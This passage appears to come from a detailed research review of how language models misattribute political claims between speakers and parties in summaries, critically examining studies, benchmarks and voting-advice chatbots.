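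*DIAL-SUMMER* counts the loss of attribution separately, as "viewpoint distortion", and its annotators found it in 20.8% of the summaries. It tended to come at the beginning, where people had explained why they were asking and the summary repeated the explanation as fact. This is often harmless, and *DIAL-SUMMER* says the seriousness of the error depends on how the summary is used. If someone says they don't have Netflix, few readers need "the user said". In a political summary, the same error would present a member's opening accusation as background information.

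Four models then judged whether each summary contained a given error. The figures below are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on summaries with the error and summaries without it, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Speaker misattribution | Viewpoint distortion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7% | 52.0% |
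| Qwen2.5 32B | 58.7% | 57.4% |

When the error is uncommon, most of the summaries flagged by a judge with about 71% accuracy would be fine. Suppose that 10% of summaries swap speakers and that the judge is right 71% of the time on both good and bad summaries. It would flag about 33 summaries in 100, and only about seven of those flags would be correct. Such a judge could pick out summaries for a person to check, but the share it flags would have to be corrected before it could be used as an estimate of the error rate. Newer judges may do better.

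The definitions carry over to politics more easily than the rates do. A conversation with an assistant has two speakers with very different roles, so a reader would easily notice a summary in which the assistant asks for a recipe. In a parliamentary debate, dozens of members discuss the same text and several may make nearly the same argument, so a model has more names to confuse and its mistakes are harder to notice. On the other hand, politicians speak at length and take recognisable positions, which could make them easier to tell apart than two people making small talk. Llama 3.3 70B also did almost as well when Deas and McKeown mixed the left's and the right's articles together. A model that sometimes confuses speakers in a chat may therefore still keep political camps apart, though the two tests differ too much for a firm conclusion.

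### Transcripts without names

Broadcasters and media-monitoring companies often work from automatic transcripts that don't identify the speakers, so the text a model receives may not show who took which position. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two speech-recognition competitions, notes that language models can make up for some wrong speaker labels when they summarise meetings. There is less reason to expect this when they summarise political debates.

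Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, removed the speaker labels and punctuation from French political debates and added typical transcription errors. In one passage, a moderator asks Nicolas Sarkozy, the conservative, for his solutions, but François Hollande, the Socialist, speaks next and promises to raise the back-to-school allowance by 25%. Without labels, the text goes straight from Sarkozy's name and the question to "I will raise", so even a careful reader could attribute Hollande's promise to Sarkozy.

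Abrougui and colleagues tested only small models, of up to eight billion parameters, because their company cannot send confidential data to outside services. The better of their two best systems, a DeepSeek model with extra training on clean debates, identified every speaker in 48.3% of the debates. Mistral 7B, prompted to work step by step, did so in 17.2% and focused on a single participant in about as many. These figures measure only whether the names appear, not whether each argument is credited to the right speaker, so correct attribution was probably even rarer.

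They also tried both systems on five of the company's own debates. Both left out some speakers, and the DeepSeek model occasionally attributed quotations to politicians it had seen during its extra training.

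## Do models report what the text says or what they expect a party to say?

In the tests on French debates, a DeepSeek model sometimes credited quotations to politicians it had seen only in its extra training. Other language models could make a similar mistake, because their training texts include years of news about what parties and politicians stand for. A *party prior* is what a model's training leads it to expect a party to say, regardless of the text in front of it. Such a prior usually helps, but when a party takes an unusual position, a model that relied on the prior might credit that position to the party that normally holds it.

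In the strong version of this hypothesis, a model's expectation of what a party would say overrides a text that plainly says something else. In the weak version, the expectation only fills gaps where the text is vague, contradictory or missing. A researcher can test the strong version by giving a model a passage in which a party takes the opposite of its real position and checking whether the answer follows the passage. To test the weak version, the researcher can show the model the same unclear passage under different party names, or under none. If the answer changes by more than chance, the name must have caused the difference.

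### What models expect parties to say

Models know party positions only moderately well from memory alone. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on answers from the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. Parties agree or disagree with a list of statements, and voters compare the parties' answers with their own. The models had to recall 4,788 answers that 64 parties gave over four federal elections. The best two, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini, got 67% right, while answering "agree" every time would have got 47.5%. Many of the 64 parties are tiny, so the models may know the main ones better.

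Models are better at identifying which party emphasises an issue most than at judging how much a single party emphasises it. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models, including Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, about eight Japanese and South Korean parties. The correct answers came from a research project that records how much of each party's manifesto deals with each issue. The models correctly picked which of four parties emphasised an issue most in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for the best fixed guess. They placed a single party correctly on a four-level scale of emphasis in only 22% of cases, whereas always choosing the lowest level would have scored 38%.

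Attia and Chudziak then stated the correct levels in the prompt, and accuracy on the scale rose to 96%. In most cases the models used the stated answer instead of their own guesses, which is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis. The evidence is mild, because a stated answer may override a weak guess more easily than a firm expectation.

Priors can also exaggerate. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, compared where models place Republicans and Democrats with where supporters of each party place themselves. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3, exaggerated the parties' positions more than human respondents did. Jeoung and colleagues describe the exaggeration with this formula:

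- Estimate for Republicans = (1 + γ) × Republican average − γ × Democratic average

An accurate estimate has a γ of zero. Suppose that on a seven-point scale, where 7 means people should pay for health care privately, Republicans average 5 and Democrats 3. With a γ of 0.5, the estimate for Republicans is 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 3 = 6. If the model exaggerates both parties equally, the gap between them widens but the midpoint stays at 4, so any claim is still closer to the same party as before. An expectation exaggerated in this way would be more likely to make the model overstate a moderate claim than attribute it to the wrong party.

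### The same words under different names

In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3, all now old, label 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. Each statement was shown under the names of four parties and with no party name. The Greens' name raised the chance of a "positive" label by 13.9 percentage points, and the name of the far-right Freedom Party raised the chance of a "negative" label by 17.2 points. The names of two centrist parties had smaller effects. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party affected human coders' labels.

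This supports the weak version. Some of the statements are vague, such as "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", and a reader who knew the party would reasonably use that knowledge to interpret them. The averages combine these statements with clearer ones, so they can't show whether a model ever followed the party's name over clear wording. The size of the effect is also uncertain, since another statistical model of the same data puts the effect of the Greens' name at 46 points.

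Names also affect how models judge a message. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, play various citizens and react to 1,075 posts by Spanish party leaders. They presented each post anonymously and under each of the three leaders' names. The name of Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party VOX, lowered support by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, about twice as much as either of the other names. The study did not test whether the model attributed claims to the correct side.

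The Spanish study also suggests that a model's priors go out of date. The simulated citizens ranked the leaders in the same order as real survey respondents in every monthly poll up to June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff. From 2025 the match weakened among respondents on the right. A summariser with old priors would have the most trouble with a party that had recently changed its position.

*Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization* (2023) replaced Joe Biden's name with Donald Trump's throughout news articles. Four summarisers of the time produced substantially different summaries of the two versions, with less emphasis on Trump. This is closer to omission than to misattribution, because a summary can mention Trump less without crediting him with anyone else's views.

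### Giving a party its opponent's position

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, ran the most direct test of the strong version. They used party answers from Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer, for the 2025 national elections. The 485 items cover seven German and eight Dutch parties. Each item contains a policy statement, one party's stance on it and the party's reasons. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the reasons as a passage of four to six sentences that opens with a bare statement of the party's position, such as "CDU/CSU supports this measure."

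In May and June 2026, Peters and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash for the party's position on each statement. They told the models to use the passages provided, cite them, and say so if the passages did not contain the answer. They gave the models the ordinary passage and five altered versions of the evidence.

| Condition | What the model received | Average score, Germany |
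|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One clear passage on the party's position | 97% |
| Noisy | The same passage among four irrelevant ones | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Counterfactual | An opposing party's passage under this party's name | Within 1 point of 97% |
| Absent | No passage | 86% |
| Vague | A passage rewritten to hide the party's position | 85% |
| Contradictory | The party's passage and an opponent's, both under this party's name | 80% |

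Three smaller models, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, judged the answers by majority vote, replying yes or no to questions from a list of 13 in three groups. The questions on faithfulness include whether the answer captures the party's stance and reasons, adds claims, or merges two opposing stances into a compromise. Those on impartiality include whether the answer softens the party's language or presents the party's views as fact. Those on calibration concern whether the answer is as certain as the evidence allows and whether it uses outside knowledge. The score is the average of the three groups.

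In the counterfactual condition, Peters and colleagues put another party's passage under the name of the party they were asking about. From the parties with the opposite stance on the statement in question, they chose the most distant one. A model might be given the arguments of the far-right AfD under the name of the left-wing Die Linke, for example. To measure the distance between two parties, they counted "agree" as 1, "neutral" as 0.5 and "disagree" as 0, then averaged the differences over all the statements that both parties had answered.

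The scores hardly moved. If the strong version were true, they would have fallen, because the models would often have reported the party's real position. But the overall score is a weak test of this. An answer that ignored the passage would still pass most of the questions, such as those about praise and loaded language, and would get between 56% and 83% under the scoring rules. If one answer in ten had ignored the passage, the average would have dropped by roughly two to four points.

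The actual drop was at most about one point, and softer language probably accounts for most of it. The pass rate for the question about softening fell by 13 points. That question is one of five in one of three equally weighted groups, so this drop lowered the overall score by 13 ÷ 15, or about 0.9 points. Unless other scores rose, the models reported the wrong position in at most a few percent of cases.

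The result would mean little if the models had no expectations for the passages to contradict. Peters and colleagues did not record what each model expected for each item, but the condition with no passage gives some indication. In that condition, 93% of the answers Claude gave from memory and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's real stance. So at least these two models knew many of the positions that the counterfactual passages reversed, and they still followed the passages.

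The test was easy in other ways. Every passage began by stating the position outright, which columnists and politicians seldom do, and each question concerned a single party, named on the passage. But the passages in PoliSum's mixed-perspective setting are unlabelled, and a model can hardly sort them without some expectation of what the left and the right usually say. The counterfactual result therefore rules out the strong version for clearly worded, labelled text, but does not show how a model would sort an unlabelled column by a conservative who favours more immigration.

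The noisy condition is closer to that problem because its irrelevant passages include other parties' positions on the same statement. The judges checked whether the answer borrowed anything from the irrelevant passages, and borrowing from another party's passage is cross-side misattribution. The near-perfect score suggests that these models rarely do this when the passages name the parties, but it doesn't show how rarely. Borrowing in one answer out of ten would have lowered the overall score by only about one point, and the score also covers borrowing from the same party's passages on other topics.

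### Softer language

Of the three models, GPT-5.4 softened party language most often under both noisy and counterfactual evidence. Pass rates fell most under counterfactual evidence, by 17 points for GPT-5.4 and nine for Claude. Peters and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rhetoric conflicts with what the model expects of the party.

Part of the drop may come simply from the language of the counterfactual passages, which is probably fiercer than that of the ordinary ones because the most distant opponent will often be a party at one end of the spectrum, such as the AfD or Die Linke. A model that softens all fierce language would do worse on these passages whichever party was named. Comparing results for each passage under its own party's name and under the opponent's would show how much of the drop comes from the name.

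The softening score also deserves less trust than the others. All three judges agreed on only 76% of these verdicts, and Peters and colleagues did not check the panel's verdicts against those of human readers. The rewriting step had also already made the texts more forceful. The German passages contained about twice as many intensifying words per 100 words as the parties' own reasons, so a model that softened such a passage may sometimes have moved it closer to what the party wrote.

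The models seldom presented a party's views as fact, although the research tools in the TikTok study sometimes presented opinions as fact. The form of the question probably helped, because an answer about a party's position naturally begins with the party's name.

### When the text leaves room for doubt

The scores fell when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory, as the weak version predicts. The three conditions led to different mistakes, and party priors explain some of those mistakes better than others.

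When given no passage, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time and scored 100%, while Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74%. Claude and Qwen almost always said that the evidence was missing, but often went on to answer from memory. The scoring rules imply that Claude did this in between a quarter and a half of its answers, and Qwen in roughly 40% to 80%. This is the clearest case of models reporting what they expect a party to say. Qwen did it most for Die Linke, where its score was 28 points lower than for the other German parties.

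Most of these answers were correct, so whether they count as failures depends on how the model is being used. A voter who asks a chatbot about Die Linke may welcome a warning with the answer. In a summary of five articles, a similar warning would add a claim that appears in none of them, and the reader would assume it came from the sources.

For the vague condition, a model rewrote each passage to sound confident while hiding the position. In one example, the CDU/CSU's support for sending weapons to Ukraine became a statement that peace in Europe is a top strategic priority. Only 61% of answers said the text was unclear. About a quarter added political claims or reasons not in the passage. The judges seldom found an answer that openly drew on outside knowledge, but a model can draw on it without saying so.

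When given two contradictory German passages, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the first and ignored the conflict. The first passage tended to be the party's real one, so the models may have favoured it because it came first, as in the PoliSum tests, or because it matched their priors about the party. Reversing the order would distinguish between these explanations. The preference did not appear in the Dutch data, so neither a general preference for the first passage nor a general reliance on priors explains it well. Claude mentioned both passages but covered neither fully.

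The models handled newer parties differently, typically merging the two passages into a single position for BSW in Germany and BBB in the Netherlands. Peters and colleagues suggest that a model without firm expectations of a party may not detect that one passage is out of character. That is plausible, but BSW gave reasons for only 17 of its 38 answers, so the German pattern comes from few items, and the topics may have been harder. The models also did badly with contradictory evidence about the CDU/CSU, although their training data must have included a great deal about those parties.

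In a summary of several articles, merging politicians' views is the more worrying mistake. Politicians in the same party disagree, and a summary that averages their views into a compromise credits the party with a position that perhaps nobody in it holds.

### Removing the party's name

Peters and colleagues repeated the baseline and vague conditions with labels such as "Party A" in place of the real names. Any mistakes caused by a model's expectations about a named party should then become less common.

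Removing the names from clear German passages mainly reduced softening. GPT-5.4's summaries regained some of the lost intensity, most for the AfD and least for the SPD, the main centre-left party. Because the passages were otherwise identical, this is good evidence that the name itself leads GPT-5.4 to tone down the AfD's language. Asking for answers in English also considerably narrowed the differences between parties. In the Netherlands, removing the names reduced softening only when the output was in English, and the effect was half as strong.

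When passages were vague, removing party names slightly improved faithfulness and calibration for most parties, but clearly worsened them for BSW with GPT-5.4 and Qwen. If expectations about named parties caused most of the overconfident answers, removing the names should have prevented most of them, but it did not. A model may still recognise a party from its arguments, so the test probably underestimates the effect of these expectations. Even so, many of the mistakes with vague text seem to come from a tendency to give an answer whichever party the question is about.

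One version of the abstract of *Polistemics* calls the failures "likely driven by party priors", which is too strong for these results. The full paper, however, acknowledges that it infers the role of priors from patterns instead of measuring them. The Dutch data reproduced the ranking of the three models and the order of difficulty of the conditions, with higher scores. The general finding that these models follow clear text and do worse with unclear text is therefore better supported than any explanation for particular parties. But that finding comes from one run per question with one fixed prompt, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

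### Chatbots that advise voters

Tools that people use in elections have made more mistakes than the models in this controlled test. Peters and colleagues cite results from *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025), which tested two German chatbots shortly before the February 2025 election. Wahl.Chat, which ran on a version of GPT-4, deviated from the official party positions in the Wahl-O-Mat in 25% of its answers, and WAHLWEISE, which ran on a Llama model, did so in 54%. Both chatbots searched party manifestos for relevant passages before answering.

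Dormuth and colleagues asked each chatbot about five parties' positions on 38 statements, wording each question two ways. Most of Wahl.Chat's deviations involved a neutral stance, such as calling a party neutral when it had agreed with the statement. It gave the opposite of the party's stance in 5.5% of cases, or about 21 of 380 answers. For a reader who wants to know which side a party is on, this figure is more relevant than the total deviation rate.

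The figure for WAHLWEISE also overstates how often it gave false positions, because Dormuth and colleagues counted refusals and complaints about missing context as "neutral". The chatbot refused to discuss the statement on abortion for any party, for example. The wording of the question also strongly affected its answers. For 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, WAHLWEISE reported agreement or neutrality when the question offered "neutral" as an option, and disagreement when the question asked only whether the party agreed.

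Some of the worst errors do not seem to come from what a model expects a party to say. The chatbot WAHLWEISE denied that the SPD wanted to continue military support for Ukraine, although the SPD held the chancellorship at the time and its manifesto explicitly called for continuing that support. A model answering from general knowledge would probably have got this right. The chatbot apparently failed to find the relevant passage and took that to mean the party was opposed.

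Wahl.Chat made a different kind of mistake about the FDP, a liberal, centre-right party that wanted to keep allowing new heating systems to run entirely on fossil fuels. The chatbot said the party "could be opposed" to this because it favours innovative, climate-friendly heating. It inferred a position from a passage about something else, much as the models in *Polistemics* did from vague evidence.

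A Dutch test from October 2025 fits the idea of party priors better. The country's data protection authority compared chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok with established voting aids. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), the chatbots named either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA as the best match in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. They hardly ever named smaller parties such as BBB and the CDA, even for voters whose views matched those parties perfectly. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots tended to send right-wing voters to the far-right PVV and left-wing voters to the green-left GroenLinks-PvdA.

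The chatbots seem to have identified which side a voter was on and then named the most prominent party on that side. A summary would make the equivalent error if it credited a smaller party's argument to a larger party on the same side. A test that sorts claims only into left and right would miss this error.

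## Do errors differ by model, topic and political direction?

No published study seems to count claims credited to the wrong side across a range of current models. Researchers have compared models on related tasks, and some have also tested whether the errors lean left or right. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) looked for unsupported sentences in answers about news articles and classified them as left or right. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) tested whether ordinary summaries are closer to Democratic or Republican versions of the same story. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had nine models label the slant of news articles and then write summaries from a given viewpoint.

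The table lists these three with the other main comparisons. The years are those in which the models came out.

| Study | Task | Models | Score | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deas and McKeown | Summarise each side of mixed opinion passages | 11, 2019–2024 | Support from the intended side's passages, 0 to 100 | Llama 3.3 70B, 47 | T5, 13 |
| *When Bigger Isn't Better* | Write one summary of left, center and right news articles | 13, 2024–2025 | Five measures of fairness | Depends on the measure | Depends on the measure |
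| Cunningham and colleagues | Summarise parliamentary debates | 5, 2024–2025 | Match with a middle speaker's speech, 0 to 1 | GPT-5, 0.42 | Gemma 3 4B, 0.06 |
| Hagar and colleagues | Answer questions about TikTok documents | 3 tools, 2025 | Responses with an error | NotebookLM, 13% | ChatGPT and Gemini, 40% |
| Peters and colleagues | Report one party's position | 3, 2026 | Combined faithfulness, impartiality and calibration | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 91.8% | Qwen3.6 Flash, 86.6% |
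| Wang and colleagues | Answer a question about one article | 4, 2023–2024 | Sentences without support | GPT-4o mini, 7.8% | DeepSeek 7B, 21.3% |
| Vijay and colleagues | Summarise one article | 4, 2023 | Lean of the summary, where 0 is even | Vicuna 7B, −0.04 | LLaMA 7B, −4.86 |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Label an article left, center or right | 9, 2024–2025 | Correct labels | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 48% | Ministral 3 14B, 33.5% |

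The scores for Deas and McKeown are averaged across the left and right summaries. The parliamentary scores come from the curve fitted to each model's results when it wrote the summary in one step.

These rankings cannot be merged. GPT-5 comes first in the parliamentary test, but ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-5, shares last place in the TikTok test. In the parliamentary test, a summary scores higher if it includes what each speaker said, while in the TikTok test, one unsupported sentence makes the whole response count as faulty. A long and thorough answer would do well in the parliamentary test but have more chances to fail in the TikTok test.

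A balanced set of summaries can still swap the two sides' arguments. Vicuna 7B's summaries lean less than any other model's in the test by Vijay and colleagues, but in PoliSum, mixing the two sides' texts lowered its faithfulness more than that of any other model.

The tasks also differ in whether the model could swap claims between articles. In the last three rows, the model read one article at a time, so it could confuse two people the article quotes but could not take a claim from an article on the other side.

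### Thirteen models and five measures

*When Bigger Isn't Better*, by Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, is the study with the most models. It introduces FairNews, a collection of 742 articles about 181 events. Every event has at least one article each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet, according to AllSides ratings. The ratings apply to publishers, so a conservative column in a left-leaning newspaper counts as left.

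Huang and colleagues tested open-weight models with one billion to 72 billion parameters from three families: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each model received all the articles about an event and was asked for one comprehensive summary, but was not asked to say what each side argues. The models received the articles in four different orders, and none of 195 statistical tests showed that the order changed the fairness scores.

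| Measure | How it works | Range across the 13 models | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | Share of sentences that a classifier labels neutral in sentiment | 36% (Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B) to 53% (Qwen2.5 72B) | Tone |
| Equal shares | Gap between the most and least common label when a classifier marks each sentence left, center or right (0 is best) | 0.48 (Gemma 3 12B) to 0.61 (Llama 3 70B) | Balance |
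| Proportional shares | Distance between the mix of source articles and the classifier's verdict on the whole summary (0 is best) | 0.41 (Gemma 3 4B) to 0.59 (Qwen2.5 72B) | Balance |
| Names kept | Share of the people, places and organisations in the articles that the summary mentions | 7% (Llama 3 70B) to 10% (Gemma 3 12B) | Omission |
| Sentiment towards names | Distance between the articles and the summary in sentiment towards the two most frequent names (0 is best) | 0.28 (Qwen2.5 7B) to 0.34 (Gemma 3 1B) | Partly attribution |

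None of these measures tests whether a summary attributes claims to the right people. For example, one FairNews event concerns the jailing of Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman. The articles report that Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to deter Trump from pardoning people in the Russia investigation. A summary that said Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, had introduced the bill would be badly wrong, but its tone and apparent slant would hardly change, and its sentiment towards Trump would stay the same.

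The sentiment measure comes closest to attribution, because exchanging an accuser and the person accused should change the sentiment towards both. However, it can also count criticism by someone as negative sentiment towards them. In the articles about Manafort, the classifier found 93% of the mentions of Giuliani neutral. One summary said that Giuliani "criticises the judge's decision", and the classifier counted this as negative sentiment towards Giuliani, although the judge was the target. With similar sentences, his negative share rose from 7% in the articles to 50% in the summaries. Huang and colleagues say the summary turns a messenger into a critic, but the articles already quote Giuliani saying that he doesn't understand the justification for jailing Manafort.

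### Are larger models better?

Huang and colleagues conclude that mid-sized models are often the fairest. The scores support this well for two of the three model families. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 8B each have the best score in their family on four of the five measures, although Gemma 3 12B has the worst on proportional shares.

Qwen2.5 does not fit the pattern. Its largest model, with 72 billion parameters, has the most neutral tone and the most equal shares, but the worst proportional shares. The 7B model scores best on sentiment and ties with the 32B model on names. Many of the gaps between models are also small. For example, Llama 3 8B mentions 8.2% of the names in the articles and Llama 3 3B mentions 7.5%, a difference few readers would notice.

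In the paper's statistical analysis, model size accounts for between 81% and 89% of the variation in the scores, and model family for only 2% to 11%. This split deserves little weight because only the 1B and 3B sizes occur in more than one family, which makes the effect of size hard to separate from the peculiarities of each model. "Mid-sized" here means 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading chatbots. The result is a reason not to assume that the 70B version of an older open model is fairer than the 8B version, but it provides very little evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

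Tests of other abilities show a clearer benefit from size, at least among small models. In PoliSum, the 70B Llama models kept the two sides apart, whereas several 7B models did not. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tests whether models can recall 4,788 positions of German parties. Small European models had a median accuracy of 31%, compared with about 59% for both medium-sized and large ones. If these are the same 4,788 answers that Dalerci and colleagues used, as seems likely from the numbers, the typical small model did worse than it would have by always answering "agree".

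Error rates depend on more than model size. DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B are equally large, but DeepSeek wrote unsupported sentences about 50% more often. Larger models from different companies can also differ widely. In the European Parliament debates, GPT-5's fitted score fell only from 0.50 for the first speaker to 0.42 for a middle one, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 0.46 to 0.17. This was a good reason to prefer GPT-5 of the two for long debates in 2025. There is no good evidence that the same ranking holds for the two companies' current models, or for claims swapped between parties.

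### Prompts that ask for fairness

Huang and colleagues then tested whether different instructions would make the summaries fairer, using the mid-sized model from each family. They wrote four prompts:

- The instruction prompt tells the model to distinguish facts from opinions and to represent different perspectives in a balanced way.
- The persona prompt only tells the model that it is an unbiased assistant.
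- The structured prompt lists several rules, such as identifying the sides in the dispute and acknowledging when an article is one-sided.
- The reference prompt gives the publisher and political leaning of every article, and asks for each viewpoint in proportion, with its original sentiment towards people and groups.

The prompts changed the three broad measures (tone and the two kinds of balance), but the effects differed between models. The structured prompt gave the most consistent improvements. In all three families, the summaries mentioned fewer of the names in the articles than before. A summary can therefore become more balanced by leaving people out, including some who hold the views it reports.

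Sentiment towards the most frequent names hardly changed under any prompt. Huang and colleagues suspect that this sentiment is too deeply embedded in the models for a prompt to change. A simpler explanation is that the measure is noisy, which could hide a real improvement. It covers only two names per event and can score a critic as if they were the person being criticised. Llama 3 1B's score ranged from 0.28 to 0.32 depending on the order of the articles, which is most of the range across all 13 models.

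Some of the prompt wording could cause new attribution errors. The structured prompt asks the model to note alternative views if the text implies them or the model can infer them. A model might then add an argument that no article contains and credit it to "critics", and the balance measures might give the summary a better score for this fabrication. The reference prompt is safer because it tells the model not to invent or infer missing perspectives. It is also the only one of the four that tells the model which side each article comes from.

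The reference prompt made the tone more neutral than the other prompts did, but Huang and colleagues report that it lowered the quality of the summaries. The evidence for lower quality is weak. They measured quality by the share of words in common with the articles, and a summary that explains who argues what needs words that the articles don't use. The published scores may also contain an error. The main ROUGE score falls by either 0.037 or 0.038 for all eight Llama and Qwen models in all four article orders, and separate runs would normally vary more than that.

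As an alternative to prompts, the largest model in each family compared that family's summaries in pairs and chose the fairest. This improved proportional shares for Gemma but worsened its other scores. It made Llama's shares more equal and barely changed Qwen's results.

Cunningham and colleagues' instruction to give all speakers in a parliamentary debate equal attention could also backfire. With GPT-5, their fitted score for a middle speaker drops from 0.42 to 0.28 when the prompt includes it, possibly because equal attention to dozens of speakers leaves only a few words for each.

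### Unsupported sentences in answers about the news

Wang and colleagues measured something closer to a factual error. They used 21,727 American political articles from AllSides, published between June 2012 and November 2022. Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about each article's main point. Four models, all small or old by current standards, then answered the question in a sentence or more, using only the article.

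A separate program, ANAH-v2, compared each sentence in the answers with the article and labelled it as supported, unverifiable or contradictory. Wang and colleagues counted unverifiable and contradictory sentences as unsupported. They then trained a classifier on AllSides articles and used it to label each unsupported sentence as left or right.

| Model | Sentences without support | Share of these classed as left | The same share, for right-leaning articles |
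|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |
| All four | – | 67.5% | 63.2% |

The ranking in the first column is probably right, because the gaps are large and all the models answered the same questions. The percentages themselves are less certain, because ANAH-v2 is only about 90% accurate. It may mislabel a larger share of sentences than it flagged for GPT-4o mini, so some of those flags are likely to be false.

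The models' error rates differed little between left-leaning and right-leaning source articles. DeepSeek's rate was 22.5% for left-leaning articles and 20.7% for right-leaning ones. The gap was about as small for Llama and Mistral, and GPT-4o mini had practically none.

Wang and colleagues also measured the entropy of the three open-weight models' next-word predictions. Entropy is low when a model gives almost all its probability to one word and high when it spreads the probability over many. If *p* is the probability of each possible word, the entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*. It averaged 0.64 in unsupported sentences and 0.32 in supported ones. In their statistical model, a one-unit increase in entropy multiplies the odds that a sentence is unsupported by 40, and an increase of 0.32, the difference between the two averages, multiplies them by about three. Entropy could help in choosing which sentences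 a person should check.

### Do the unsupported sentences really lean left?

*Directional Hallucinations* claims that unsupported sentences lean left even when the article leans right. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a left-leaning expectation that appears when a model guesses. The claim depends entirely on the classifier, which labelled 74% of test articles correctly and had an F1 score of 0.74.

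Such a classifier makes the sentences look less connected to their sources than they are. For about 57% of the unsupported sentences, the label matched the side of the article. Wang and colleagues conclude that the other 43% introduce perspectives absent from the article. But even if every sentence had taken its article's side, a classifier that is wrong 26% of the time would have found agreement in only 74% of cases. If *t* is the true rate of agreement and the mistakes are random, then:

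- Observed agreement = 0.74 × *t* + 0.26 × (1 − *t*)
- 0.57 = 0.26 + 0.48 × *t*
- *t* = 0.31 ÷ 0.48 = 0.65

The true agreement would then be about 65%, so some of the reported drift comes from the measuring tool.

However, the classifier's random mistakes don't explain the overall lean to the left. As Wang and colleagues point out, random errors would hide a lean rather than create one. On test articles, the classifier recognised 77% of left-leaning articles and wrongly labelled 30% of right-leaning ones as left. If it made the same mistakes on sentences, the 63.2% for right-leaning articles would correspond to a true left-leaning share of (0.632 − 0.30) ÷ (0.77 − 0.30), or about 71%.

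The main concern is that the classifier may not work on these sentences. It was trained on headlines and opening paragraphs of articles by journalists, up to 256 tokens at a time, but was used to classify single sentences written by language models. It also had no label for neutral sentences. If it tends to label short, factual or formal sentences as left-leaning, nearly any model's output will seem to lean left.

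The classifier may have worked badly on single sentences. The published shares and their margins of error imply that it labelled about 70% of the unsupported sentences from left-leaning articles as left, against 63% of those from right-leaning articles. That gap is seven points, compared with 47 points on whole articles. Either the slant of the unsupported sentences has little to do with the slant of the article, or the classifier can barely tell left from right in a single sentence.

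Classifying the tens of thousands of supported sentences in the same answers would help to decide between these explanations. If the classifier labelled 45% of them as left, the lean in the unsupported sentences would look real, but if it labelled 65% as left, there would be little or no drift. Wang and colleagues do not report this baseline. Whole articles are not a suitable substitute for it, though they point out that the classifier labelled only 53.4% of the test articles as left.

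The finding that the lean was stronger in DeepSeek's and Llama's more uncertain sentences relies on the same labels, so it has the same weakness. There was no such link for Mistral. The leftward drift is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

### Ordinary summaries of five American issues

Vijay and colleagues looked for a political lean without labelling any sentence as left or right. They used Google News to collect 20,344 articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models, all from 2023, summarised every article three times, once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one.

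They then trained one classifier to tell the ordinary summaries from the Democratic ones, and another to tell them from the Republican ones. If two sets of summaries are very similar, a classifier can only guess, and its accuracy will be near 50%. The score is the difference between the two accuracies:

- Lean = accuracy for Democratic versus ordinary − accuracy for Republican versus ordinary

A negative score means that the ordinary summaries are harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones. The scores, in percentage points, were as follows.

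| Issue | LLaMA 7B | PaLM 2 | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | −5.21 | −9.49 | −1.14 | +1.33 | −3.63 |
| Healthcare | −6.14 | −4.14 | −2.83 | +0.75 | −3.09 |
| Abortion | −4.30 | −2.39 | −3.51 | −0.96 | −2.79 |
| Immigration | −5.66 | −0.89 | −2.95 | −0.79 | −2.57 |
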